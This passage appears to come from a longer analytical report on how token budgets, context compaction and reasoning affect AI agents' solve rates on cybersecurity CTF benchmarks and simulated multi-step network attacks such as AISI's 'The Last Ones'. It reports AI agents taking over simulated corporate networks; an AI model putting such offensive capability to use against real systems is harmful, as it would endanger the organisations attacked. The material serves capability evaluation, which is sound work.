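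AISI's log-linear curve averages over tasks of every length, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from agents solving longer tasks and how much from agents solving more tasks of the same length. Separate curves for tasks of about one hour, four hours and twelve hours would show this. If each curve rose steeply at its own budget and then leveled off, the smooth overall rise would come mainly from agents solving longer tasks. If the curve for one-hour tasks kept rising from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, agents would be benefiting from extra tokens on tasks of the same length.

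## Why the curves flatten, and how context handling delays it

All ten of the CTF curves that McFadyen and colleagues plotted were still rising at 50 million tokens, while Wei and colleagues' much weaker agent stopped improving at 40 turns. A plateau doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached the limit of its ability. It can have four causes:

| Cause | How a tester can recognize it |
|---|---|
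| The test set is nearly solved | The solve rate is close to 100%, so few runs are left that could still succeed |
| The remaining challenges are beyond the model | Fresh attempts at them fail too, while a stronger model solves them under the same conditions |
| The runs are stuck | The agent repeats commands or keeps following a wrong idea, and fresh attempts at the same challenge sometimes succeed |
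| The test conditions stop the runs | Many failed runs end at the same limit, and the solve rate rises when the tester loosens it |

A curve can flatten for several of these reasons at once, because it averages over many challenges.

### Challenges that are too easy or too hard

A nearly solved test set is the easiest cause of flattening to spot. Mythos Preview had already reached the ceiling on AISI's longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 was close to the ceiling on Cybench.

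Broken tasks in a test set can also make the curve level off early, below 100%, and they look just like tasks that are too hard for the model. McFadyen and colleagues left out three of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks because the scoring programs didn't reliably return a result.

The FrontierMath results suggest that curves flatten sooner when tasks are too hard for the model. The two oldest models tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued earlier, while the later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. All six models had the same scaffold and budget, so the test conditions alone can't explain the difference. The evidence is thin because the test used only 12 problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

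Solve rates also don't show the difference between an agent that gets nowhere and one that almost succeeds. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested ten models on ten CTF challenges in which the agent has to break into a virtual machine. In preliminary tests, no agent got the final flag in any challenge, so a solve-rate curve would have been flat at zero. They therefore divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password, and measured the share that each agent completed. The averages ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 35% for the best. With partial credit, a tester can see whether an agent is still making progress when its solve-rate curve is flat.

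### Stuck runs

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also read 60 runs by hand. The agents had up to 60 steps but made most of their progress in the first 20 and then tended to get lost. Some kept repeating the same failing commands or started over several times. Others got ordinary user access and searched for the flag without first getting the administrator rights they needed. Most of the models knew how to use the tools but had more trouble combining what they had seen over many steps and giving up a plan that wasn't working.

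Counting repeated commands doesn't catch every stuck agent, because an agent can keep making new observations about a weakness that doesn't exist. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 web challenges on one machine and left the agents to find and attack them without guidance. Repeated observations made up less than 5% of what each model recorded, yet the best model found only 11 correct flags.

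Fresh attempts are a better test. If new runs solve a challenge that a long run failed, the challenge wasn't beyond the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
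| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, ten runs of 1 million tokens solved 6.3 percentage points more of the tasks than one run of 10 million, so some of the long runs failed at tasks the models could solve. Fresh starts helped much less on SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that most of the remaining tasks there were too hard for the models, at least with this scaffold. The comparison doesn't include CTFs, and it probably underestimates how many long runs got stuck on solvable tasks, because each fresh attempt had only a tenth of the tokens.

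### Why heavy token use is a poor guide

The best model in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' test used fewer tokens than several weaker ones:

| Model | Tokens per challenge | Steps per run | Checkpoints completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 31.9 million | 57.0 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 43.7 million | 59.9 | 22% |
| Devstral 2512 | 56.0 million | 53.2 | 21% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 58.1 million | 59.7 | 20% |
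| Nova-2 Lite | 46.4 million | 55.4 | 13% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 8.8 million | 23.1 | 12% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the volume of interaction than on how well the agent reasons and chooses its actions. This fairly summarizes the differences between the models, but it doesn't show how a larger budget would affect any one of them. Suppose doubling the budget from 30 million to 60 million tokens raises model A's solve rate from 35% to 40% and model B's from 15% to 20%. If A runs with 30 million tokens and B with 60 million, B scores 15 points lower, even though doubling the budget adds 5 points for either model.

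Comparing failed runs with successful ones has a similar problem. Rani and colleagues work through each target with a chain of agents. When one agent has spent its budget, the next takes over with a summary of what the others found. They tested two models with three combinations of budget per agent and number of agents:

| Model | Budget per agent | Most agents allowed | Agents used per solved target | Agents used per dead end | Average cost per target |
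|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.15 | 10 | 1.2 | 8.1 | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.30 | 7 | 1.2 | 4.3 | $1.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.00 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.9 | $1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.15 | 10 | 1.7 | 9.3 | $4.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.30 | 7 | 1.9 | 5.1 | $4.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.00 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | $5.51 |

The system used far more agents on dead ends than on solved targets in every setting. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that extra agents mostly repeat the same kind of exploration without correcting earlier mistakes. But part of the gap is automatic, as it was for D-CIPHER's failed runs, because unsuccessful attempts keep adding agents until they near the limit. Dead ends used eight or nine agents when the limit was ten, and just under four when it was four.

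Rani and colleagues also conclude that larger budgets don't steadily improve performance. GPT-5.2 solved 25, 22 and 24 of the 40 targets in the three settings, and Opus 4.5 solved 10, 10 and 15. However, the settings barely changed the agents' spending. Raising GPT-5.2's budget per agent from $0.15 to $1.00 lowered its average cost per target from $1.90 to $1.70, partly because agents could ask for extensions and the limit on their number fell at the same time. The experiment therefore compares ways of dividing up similar amounts of money. The counts of solved targets are also hard to interpret because each model found only seven correct flags in the main test.

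### When a limit ends the run

Run records differ depending on which limit ended the runs. A turn cap ends runs at the same turn, and a timeout ends them after the same elapsed time. A full context window ends them at the same history length, which might be turn 40 in a run with long outputs and turn 150 in a run with short ones. Runs ended by a submission limit have budget left and several wrong flags in the log.

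Even when many runs end at a limit, that doesn't prove the limit caused the plateau, because a stuck run also continues until something stops it. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 57 steps with a cap of 60, so the cap must have stopped many of its runs. If most of its progress came in the first 20 steps, as in the runs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues read by hand, a cap of 120 might have added little, but only runs with that cap could confirm this.

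Testers can prevent some limits from affecting their results. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues set a 90-minute timeout on each model call and repeated every run that reached it, so these timeouts can't explain any of the plateaus.

### From full history to compaction

The context window is the limit that matters most in long runs. Scaffolds handle the history in four main ways.

An agent that keeps its **full history** can see everything it has done until its context window is full. Al-Kaswan and colleagues considered only models with windows of at least 250,000 tokens because commands, outputs and plans all had to fit into one history.

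With **truncation**, the scaffold drops old turns, as the Cybench agent's does, or cuts long outputs short. This can remove one cause of a plateau by keeping the context window from filling up, but it can add to another because the agent may repeat a failed attempt that it can no longer see.

**Summaries.** A model condenses part of the work, such as a long command output in EnIGMA or an executor's report in D-CIPHER.

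**Compaction.** Each time the history reaches a set trigger, the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with a summary, and the same run continues.

McFadyen and colleagues set the trigger at 130,000 tokens for every model in their main experiment, while Kassianik and colleagues set it at 90% of each model's context window. Kassianik and colleagues' scaffold uses the provider's built-in compaction when possible and a written summary otherwise.

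A fixed trigger is the same for all models but leaves much of a large window unused. With a trigger at 90% of the window, a model with a 200,000-token window compacts at 180,000 tokens, and one with a 1-million-token window compacts at 900,000. The second model keeps more detail but has to reprocess a much longer history on every turn.

A later trigger means fewer summaries but also fewer turns for the same budget. The following table assumes, as in the earlier example, that each turn adds 2,000 tokens and that the summaries are very short. It also supposes that each summary has a 95% chance of keeping some important detail, such as a password the agent found early on:

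| Trigger | Turns between summaries | Turns for 50 million tokens | Summaries in the run | Chance that the detail survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 tokens | 65 | about 770 | 11 | 57% |
| 180,000 tokens | 90 | about 550 | 6 | 74% |

A scaffold that rewrites its summary many times can lose important information, even if each summary is fairly reliable. If a summary omits a password, for example, the agent may be able to find it again, but that takes more turns.

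Compaction probably had little effect on many of the shorter runs. If each turn added 2,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's average Cybench run of about 21 tool calls would have produced a history of only about 42,000 tokens, which Kassianik and colleagues' scaffold would not have needed to compact.

### What a summary can lose

A summary of a CTF run has to keep exact strings, such as addresses and passwords, and a record of what the agent has already tried. The agent may otherwise repeat a failed attempt that the summary left out, or spend the rest of the run on a guess that was recorded as fact.

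Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured how much the quality of such summaries can vary, though their summaries were for scoring the runs and the agents never saw them. One model summarized the log of a run, and a second model judged from the summary which checkpoints the agent had completed. They compared the judge's decisions with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in each of these cases:

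| Model that wrote the summary | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 |

The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.78. The judge came close to that with the best summaries and did worse than chance with the worst. Since the judge was the same, the difference must come from the summaries. An agent depends less on its summary than this judge did, because it can go back to the computer and check. But a summary that misleads a judge about which steps succeeded could mislead an agent too.

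An agent can avoid losing its results during compaction by saving them to files. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that their agents rarely did this and often redid earlier work. Rani and colleagues build the memory into the scaffold, which passes a record of failed attempts to the next agent. After three agents have failed at a target, a separate critic model can also suggest a change of direction.

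In one of Rani and colleagues' case studies, five agents in a row failed to find the flag. The critic judged that the fourth and fifth were stuck and suggested ideas that no agent had tried. The sixth agent tried one of these ideas and found the flag in four rounds, for $0.30. The whole chain cost $4.05. The researchers argue that no single agent could have solved the challenge on its small budget. But they didn't give one agent the full $4.05 and its complete history, so the example doesn't show that handing over summaries works better than a single long run.

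The effect of compaction on CTF solve rates remains unclear for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction throughout, as did Kassianik and colleagues, and neither group compared these runs with runs that didn't use it. Palisade's researchers switched their agent from a short history to a full one, but they changed the tools and prompts at the same time. The three settings in Rani and colleagues' budget experiment come closest to a comparison, since a chain with fewer agents involves fewer summaries. Opus 4.5 solved 15 targets with at most four agents and 10 with at most ten, but with only 40 targets, that difference could easily be due to chance.

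A direct test would be to run the same model on the same challenges with the same total token budget, once with compaction and once without. If the solve-rate curves separated only after the uncompacted runs had filled their context windows, compaction would be working by removing the window limit. If they separated earlier, the lower token use per turn or the summaries themselves would be affecting the result.

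### Why other fields level off sooner

McFadyen and colleagues found very different gains from larger budgets outside cybersecurity. The tested ranges differ so much that the gains are easier to compare per doubling:

| Benchmark | Budget range, in tokens | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Overall gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.03 points |
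| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.4 points | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |

Terminal-Bench scores rose only 1.3 points in total, but the budget grew by less than half a doubling. The gain per doubling was almost as large as FrontierMath's. This fits the CTF curves, since agents work at a command line in both Terminal-Bench and CTFs.

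One possible explanation is that agents make better use of a large budget when they can check their own work. An agent in a CTF can try an attack and see whether it works, and it can often recognize a flag by its format. A model answering a medical question on HealthBench has no tools and no comparable test. McFadyen and colleagues call it a plausible interpretation that longer runs help when a task lets an agent search, revise, use tools or check its own work.

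Their feedback condition partly tests this explanation, because the scaffold tells the agent whether each answer is right and the agent no longer needs to check for itself. If poor self-checking caused the plateaus, feedback should make larger budgets more useful. It did on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain almost doubled. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 0.3 points with or without feedback, so agents there must have stopped improving for another reason. Feedback didn't prevent the plateau on HealthBench either, although the agents learned only their total score and not which parts of the answer were wrong. The models also gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam with neither tools nor feedback, which is hard to explain if poor self-checking causes plateaus.

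Self-checking therefore explains at most some of the differences. An agent that detects a wrong answer still has to find a different approach, and in the failed SWE-Bench Pro runs, agents mostly kept resubmitting the same wrong answer.

The scaffold also had a rule that ended such runs. After three or more submissions with no other work in between, a separate model checked whether they were equivalent, and the scaffold stopped the run if they were. Raising the cap couldn't help a run stopped this way. On HealthBench, the rule ended at least 99.5% of runs, so the flat curve there mostly shows that the models had settled on an answer long before 10 million tokens.

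McFadyen and colleagues describe this rule only for the five benchmarks in their main experiment, and the CTF data came from earlier tests. If the CTF runs had no such rule, an agent that repeated a wrong flag could continue and perhaps recover. Some of the difference between CTFs and other fields may come from the scaffold, though the rule ended runs only when the agent had already stopped making progress.

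Even within security, making more tool calls doesn't always help. On Kassianik and colleagues' defensive benchmark, the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls per question. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 calls in total, so it had little room left to improve. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 calls and earned 73.0%. The 488 extra calls under its doubled cost cap barely raised its score. The agents received a hint after each wrong answer, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result. Kassianik and colleagues attribute success on these tasks to choosing searches carefully rather than to reasoning more.

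### When further turns stop being worth their cost

In AISI and Irregular's tests, the cost per success on hard challenges fell to a minimum and then rose. The minimum comes at the point where one more success starts to cost more than the average success so far. Let $h(t)$ be the chance per token that a run still going after $t$ tokens finds the flag. The next success then costs about

$$\frac{1}{h(t)}$$

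tokens. In the invented example of ten runs, the agents had used 21 million tokens per success by the cap of 12 million. The five runs still going then used another 170 million tokens and produced one more flag.

If $h$ stayed constant, the cost per success would be the same at every budget. A rising cost therefore means that each additional token is less likely to produce a success in the remaining runs. Stuck runs would have this effect, so a minimum in the cost per success is a reasonable sign that many of the turns after it are wasted.

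A rise in tokens used per success under a larger cap doesn't prove that runs are getting stuck, because it can also happen when none are. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per million tokens of solving one challenge and a 1% chance of solving another, and that neither chance changes during a run. With the same number of runs at each, the agent uses about 22 million tokens per success under a cap of 10 million and 36 million under a cap of 50 million. The figure rises because runs at the easier challenge tend to finish early, so most of the extra tokens go to the harder one. To rule this out, testers can calculate tokens per success for each challenge separately.

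The growing history can also raise the number of tokens needed per success. If an agent has a 2% chance of finding the flag on every turn and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the expected number of tokens per success is about 1 million at turn 10 and 6 million at turn 60, because turn 60 uses six times as many tokens for the same chance of success. Once compaction keeps the history at about 65,000 tokens on average, the figure stays at about 3.3 million however long the run continues. Compaction can therefore move the minimum to a larger budget even if it doesn't improve the agent's chance of success on each turn.

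## How reasoning models changed the curve

A newer model's solve-rate curve can improve on an older one's in four ways. The new model can start finding flags at a smaller budget, score higher at every budget, gain more from each increase in the budget, or keep improving after the old model has stopped. Each hypothetical new model below shows one of these changes, compared with an old model that gains 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens until it stops improving at 10 million.

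| Model | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Starts earlier | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Scores higher throughout | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Rises more steeply | 0% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Flattens later | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

At 1 million tokens, a single test can't distinguish the model that starts earlier from the one that scores higher throughout, and it shows no improvement in the model that flattens later. At 100 million tokens, the last three models all score 30%, and the one that starts earlier looks no better than the old model.

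Bouchari and colleagues compared GPT-4.1, a chat model, with GPT-5, a reasoning model, at a cap of 50 turns. Using the same simple agent and three runs per challenge, GPT-4.1 solved 9 of the 30 web challenges at least once and GPT-5 solved 19. GPT-5 averaged slightly fewer turns per run (32 against 37), but its runs lasted twice as long, and each turn took about 2.4 times as long. This is consistent with GPT-5 reasoning more before each command. The scores don't show what caused the gap in solve rates, since GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4.1 in other ways.

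### The o1 test of December 2024

A more informative comparison comes from US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British AI safety institutes, which tested OpenAI's o1 shortly before its release. US AISI ran o1 and four other models ten times each on each of the 40 Cybench challenges. A run ended when the agent submitted the flag or had written 100 messages. Each message contained one tool call, so the limit was 100 turns. US AISI then applied caps of 1 to 100 messages to the completed runs, the range that Wei and colleagues list for the test.

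The table compares the results at 100 turns with those that Zhang and colleagues got with 15 turns on the same benchmark:

| Model | Type | 15 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Chat | 17.5% | 26.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Chat | | 29.8% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| o1 | Reasoning | | 34.5% |

US AISI shows the results at each message count only in a graph. It reports that o1 was no more efficient than the best of the other models at low message counts, but kept solving more challenges at higher counts, where the others had leveled off more noticeably.

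But this wasn't true of all reasoning models. The models that leveled off sooner included o1-preview. Even with 100 turns, it finished slightly behind the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 points behind the newer one, so training a model to reason was evidently not enough to put it ahead.

o1-preview looks better when US AISI's results are compared with Zhang and colleagues'. It scored 15.8 points higher in US AISI's test, while GPT-4o gained 8.5 points and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.7. A reasoning model may therefore have benefited more from the extra turns. But US AISI also let the agents see their full history, gave them more tools and fixed bugs in some challenges, and any of these changes could have helped o1-preview more than the others. Zhang and colleagues' scores are also coarse because they come from one attempt at each challenge, and o1-preview's 10% was only four flags.

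A few challenges account for most of o1's lead. Out of 400 runs for each model, o1 succeeded in about 19 more than the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fourteen of o1's successes were on three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, and ten of those were on one challenge, *Permuted*. If o1 tended to solve *Permuted* late in its runs, much of the late rise in its curve could come from that challenge alone.

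The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added ways to recover from errors, but a version without these faults might have scored higher. The message limit, however, favored o1 over the chat models because it didn't count the reasoning o1 did before each command. If the curves were plotted against tokens instead, o1's would start further to the right relative to those of the chat models.

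UK AISI ran its half of the test on 47 other challenges, 32 of them private, and o1 didn't lead on these. With ten attempts per challenge, o1 solved 79% of the technical non-expert challenges, while the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90%. At the apprentice level, Claude solved 46%, while US AISI and UK AISI give o1's score as 46% in one place and 36% in another. UK AISI considered these differences within the margin of error. It didn't publish results by turn, so its half of the test doesn't show when the curves flattened.

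### Turning reasoning on and off

Running the same model with and without reasoning would be a better test, because nothing else about the model would change. Honarvar and colleagues made this comparison, but they used a single token budget, so their results can't show whether reasoning changes the shape of the curve. They also chose challenges that strong models could already solve, which left little room for reasoning to improve the results.

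Anyone testing at several budgets would also have to state whether the scaffold keeps each turn's reasoning in the history. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its history on every turn, and reasoning takes another 4,000. Counting the whole history again on each turn, a run of 30 turns without reasoning uses about 0.93 million tokens. With reasoning, it uses about 1.05 million (13% more) if the scaffold drops the reasoning from the history, and 2.8 million (three times as much) if the scaffold keeps it. The same 30 commands could therefore appear at very different points on an axis of total tokens.

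### A year of reasoning models

The ten CTF curves that McFadyen and colleagues plotted can't replace such a test, because even the oldest model, o3, is a reasoning model. The curves show how reasoning models improved between April 2025 and April 2026.

AISI and Irregular's joint study probably has the same limitation. AISI doesn't name the older models in its text. McFadyen and colleagues got some of their CTF data from this study and list no chat models, so the older models were probably reasoning models too. AISI has also run a chat model, GPT-4o, in simulated network attacks, which are much longer than most CTF challenges.

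McFadyen and colleagues use Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares every pair of models, to summarize how the curves changed. It is 1 if the newer model in every pair has the higher value and −1 if the newer model in every pair has the lower one.

| Benchmark | Budget at which success begins | Solve rate at the cap | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs | −0.360 | +0.944 | +0.944 |
| Terminal-Bench | −0.467 | +0.867 | +0.600 |
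| SWE-Bench Pro | −0.333 | +0.414 | +0.200 |

When models were compared in pairs on CTFs, the newer one had the higher final solve rate in about 97% of pairs, but it started succeeding at a smaller budget in only about 68%. Whether newer models' solve rates also level off at larger budgets cannot be determined from these data, because none of the ten curves had reached a plateau by 50 million tokens.

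The weak result for the start of the curve may come from McFadyen and colleagues' 5% threshold, which a model passes with only 18 successes in its 355 runs. All 18 could come from four easy challenges, so this measure doesn't show how quickly a model solves the other 67.

The strong result for the slope isn't separate evidence from the result for the final solve rate. For the CTF curves, the average slope from the start of success to the cap is roughly

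$$\text{slope} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - 5}{\log_{10}(\text{cap}/\text{start})},$$

where $y(\text{cap})$ is the final solve rate in percent. If two models start at about the same budget, the one with the higher final solve rate must have the steeper average slope.

A model can also have a steep average slope but gain little from the last part of its budget. For example, two models might both reach 5% at 100,000 tokens and 65% at 50 million, a slope of about 22 points per tenfold increase. If one had already reached 60% at 1 million tokens, the remaining 49 million would add only 5 points. If the other rose steadily at that slope, they would add about 38. AISI's comparison of older and newer models at large budgets is better evidence that newer models gain more from long runs.

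### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues also check, challenge by challenge, whether newer models solve new challenges or solve the same ones with fewer tokens or more often. They say a model "unlocks" a challenge if at least two of its five runs succeed, which excludes challenges it solved only once, perhaps by luck.

| Component | What it measures | CTF coefficient | Newest model compared with oldest |
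|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Whether the model unlocks a challenge | +0.488 | 49 points more likely |
| Efficiency | Base-10 logarithm of the output tokens in a typical successful run, at unlocked challenges | −0.599 | 75% fewer tokens |
| Reliability | Share of runs that succeed, at unlocked challenges | +0.218 | 22 points higher |

McFadyen and colleagues scale the models' release dates from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest, then subtract the average. For CTFs, each coefficient is therefore the estimated change over the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, for a challenge of average difficulty. A 49-point rise in reach means about 35 more of the 71 challenges.

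Reach and reliability improved most at hard challenges. McFadyen and colleagues measure difficulty by how often the other models solve a challenge. At one where the others' solve rate is 30 points below average, the estimated gain in reach is

$$0.488 + 0.3 \times 0.760 \approx 0.72,$$

or 72 points. At a challenge 30 points easier than average, it is only 26 points, largely because the older models could already solve most challenges of that kind.

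CTFs showed the largest efficiency gain of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues studied. The newest model needed about 75% fewer output tokens than the oldest on CTFs, compared with about 33% fewer on Terminal-Bench and 19% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. Efficiency didn't change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers conclude that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability, and less consistently in efficiency, which is fair for the six benchmarks as a group but understates the gain on CTFs.

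The 75% estimate compares models that unlocked different sets of challenges. On the 27 challenges that all ten models unlocked, the saving was about 60%. These are the easiest challenges in the suite, which suggests that newer models save more tokens on hard challenges than on easy ones. The full regression also supports this pattern. Its interaction of +0.766 between generation and ease implies savings of about 85% on challenges 30 points harder than average and 57% on those 30 points easier. McFadyen and colleagues interpret a positive sign the opposite way in their guide to the coefficients, but their equation supports the interpretation used here. They also warn that the interactions are unstable, so the size of the difference is less reliable than its direction.

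Output tokens are only a small part of the tokens used in a long run, so the reduction in total tokens could be much larger or smaller than 75%. If a newer model finds the flag in 15 turns instead of 60, and each turn adds the usual 2,000 tokens, its output falls to a quarter but its input falls from 3.7 million tokens to 0.24 million. If it still takes 60 turns but writes less on each, its input falls far less, because command results still fill the history.

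The budget also determines whether an improvement counts as reach or efficiency. Suppose an older model needs 8 million tokens to solve a challenge and a newer one needs 2 million. With a cap of 50 million tokens, both models solve it, so the improvement counts as efficiency. With AISI's standard cap of 2.5 million, only the newer model solves it, so the same improvement counts as reach. A small budget will therefore make newer models seem to have gained more new abilities than they have, and will miss any gains on challenges that need more tokens than the cap.

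### Challenges where newer models do worse

AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. It gives no further details, such as how large a drop has to be to count.

Some of these reversals could be due to chance. If an older model succeeds in 60% of runs at a challenge and a newer one in 80%, the newer model will still have fewer successes about 14% of the time when each gets five runs. If both succeed in 60% of runs, the newer one will have fewer successes about 37% of the time. A count of challenges on which the newer model scored lower would therefore include many on which it is equally good or better.

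The o1 test had a larger reversal on a web challenge called *motp*, where o1 found the flag in one of ten runs and another model found it in six. This could still be chance, because the largest reversal among 40 challenges will usually look striking. UK AISI also found a practitioner-level challenge that the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved and o1 didn't. So testers can't assume that a newer model will solve everything its predecessor could, even when its whole curve is higher.

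### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI also found that, for the best models released over the previous year, the growth trend in 80% time horizon was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

The two results are compatible because they describe different budgets. On a logarithmic scale, a trend that is 60% steeper has a doubling time 1.6 times shorter. If the horizon at 2.5 million tokens still doubled every 4.7 months, the horizon at 50 million would double every

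$$\frac{4.7}{1.6} \approx 2.9$$

months. This is only an illustration, because the earlier estimate starts in late 2024 and the comparison of budgets covers a single year. AISI doesn't state the doubling time at either budget for that year.

The steeper trend means that the benefit of a larger budget has grown. At these doubling times, the horizon grows about 6-fold in a year at 2.5 million tokens and 17-fold at 50 million. The larger budget now multiplies the best models' horizon by about 7, from 2 hours to 14. A year earlier, it would have multiplied it by only about 2.4. This fits AISI's account of older models that gained little from longer runs.

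AISI's figures for individual models show a smaller difference. Between the "recent" model and the current best ones, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 2 hours at the smaller budget and from 4 hours to 14 at the larger one. On a logarithmic scale, the increase at the larger budget is about 14% larger. These figures don't contradict the 60% estimate, since they are rounded and AISI fitted its trend to more models, but they show how much such an estimate can depend on which models it includes.

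The trend also depends on the shaky 14-hour estimate. If the true figure were 10 hours and the rest of the illustration stayed the same, the trend at 50 million tokens would be about 41% steeper instead of 60% steeper.

### Other possible causes

Reasoning was one of several changes between the chat models of 2024 and the models of 2026. Scaffolds also improved, context windows grew, and developers trained models to use tools over many turns.

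Better scaffolds probably explain part of the rise in published scores since 2024. They are a weaker explanation for the differences between models in AISI's tests, which all used the same type of scaffold. Even so, one scaffold may suit some models better than others. The institutes that tested o1 had to adapt their scaffolding before the model could use its tools reliably.

A longer context window could make a curve flatten later by giving the agent room for more turns. This may have mattered in the o1 test, because the agents received a record of every earlier step. At 2,000 tokens per turn, a 128,000-token window would fill up after 64 turns, while a 200,000-token window would last for all 100. Longer windows are a less likely explanation for the later results, because those agents had compaction.

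In agentic training, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on whole tasks, so that it learns to keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. AISI says earlier models lacked these skills in long runs. A model could acquire them without reasoning for longer before each command.

One result from outside cybersecurity suggests that newer models are better at recovering. On Terminal-Bench, McFadyen and colleagues found that the advantage of ten short runs over one long run shrank with newer models (its correlation with release date was −0.73). For Claude Opus 4.6, ten short runs did worse than one long run with the same total budget. If newer models get stuck less often, a fresh start should help them less and extra turns should help them more.

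All ten of McFadyen and colleagues' models were reasoning models, so the large gains between April 2025 and April 2026 must come from changes that developers made after the switch from chat models, such as better reasoning, agentic training or other improvements. The CTF results can't separate agentic training from better reasoning, because McFadyen and colleagues measure a model's generation by its release date, which reflects everything that developers changed.

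## Token budgets in multi-step network attack simulations

Most CTF challenges test one or two skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. A real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many computers and, as AISI points out, can occupy human experts for days or weeks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. Evaluators have therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack in one run.

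### Counting steps instead of flags

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI and Irregular describe the range in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

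Agents rarely finish a range, so testers give partial credit for completed steps, much as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did with checkpoints. If run $i$ has completed $c_i(t)$ steps after $t$ tokens, the average score over $N$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{c_i(t)}{32}.$$

A run on The Last Ones can raise the curve in as many as 32 small jumps, rather than the single jump of a CTF run.

However, the average can hide large differences. An agent that completes 16 steps in every run has the same score as one that completes every step in half its runs and none in the others, but only the second ever takes over the network.

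In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step simulation The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18. If the agent were equally likely to succeed at every step, a 30% completion rate would imply a 96.3% chance of success per step, and the failed runs would average only about 12 steps. The agent therefore seems to have had more trouble with the later steps, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

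*RangeFactory* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,148 simulated networks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 23.5% of the attacks and averaged 32.9% progress along the attack chains, so its failed runs got only about 12% of the way on average. The limits were 300 turns and one hour, but the median run used 86 tool calls and 27.4 minutes, so many of the failed runs probably ended before reaching either limit.

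Network size also affects how many turns an agent needs. In the same benchmark, placing an attack in a larger network raised the median number of tool calls by 51 to 74%, with only a moderate effect on success. A limit that is generous for a small network could be too low for the same attack in a large one.

### From 10 million to 100 million tokens

AISI's April report plots steps completed on The Last Ones against total tokens. The number of runs behind each curve varies:

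| Models | Runs up to 10 million tokens | Runs up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

AISI found that models kept making progress across the budgets it tested. At 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, second to Mythos Preview. The curves for GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 stop at 10 million tokens, so they don't show whether these older models would have progressed further with more.

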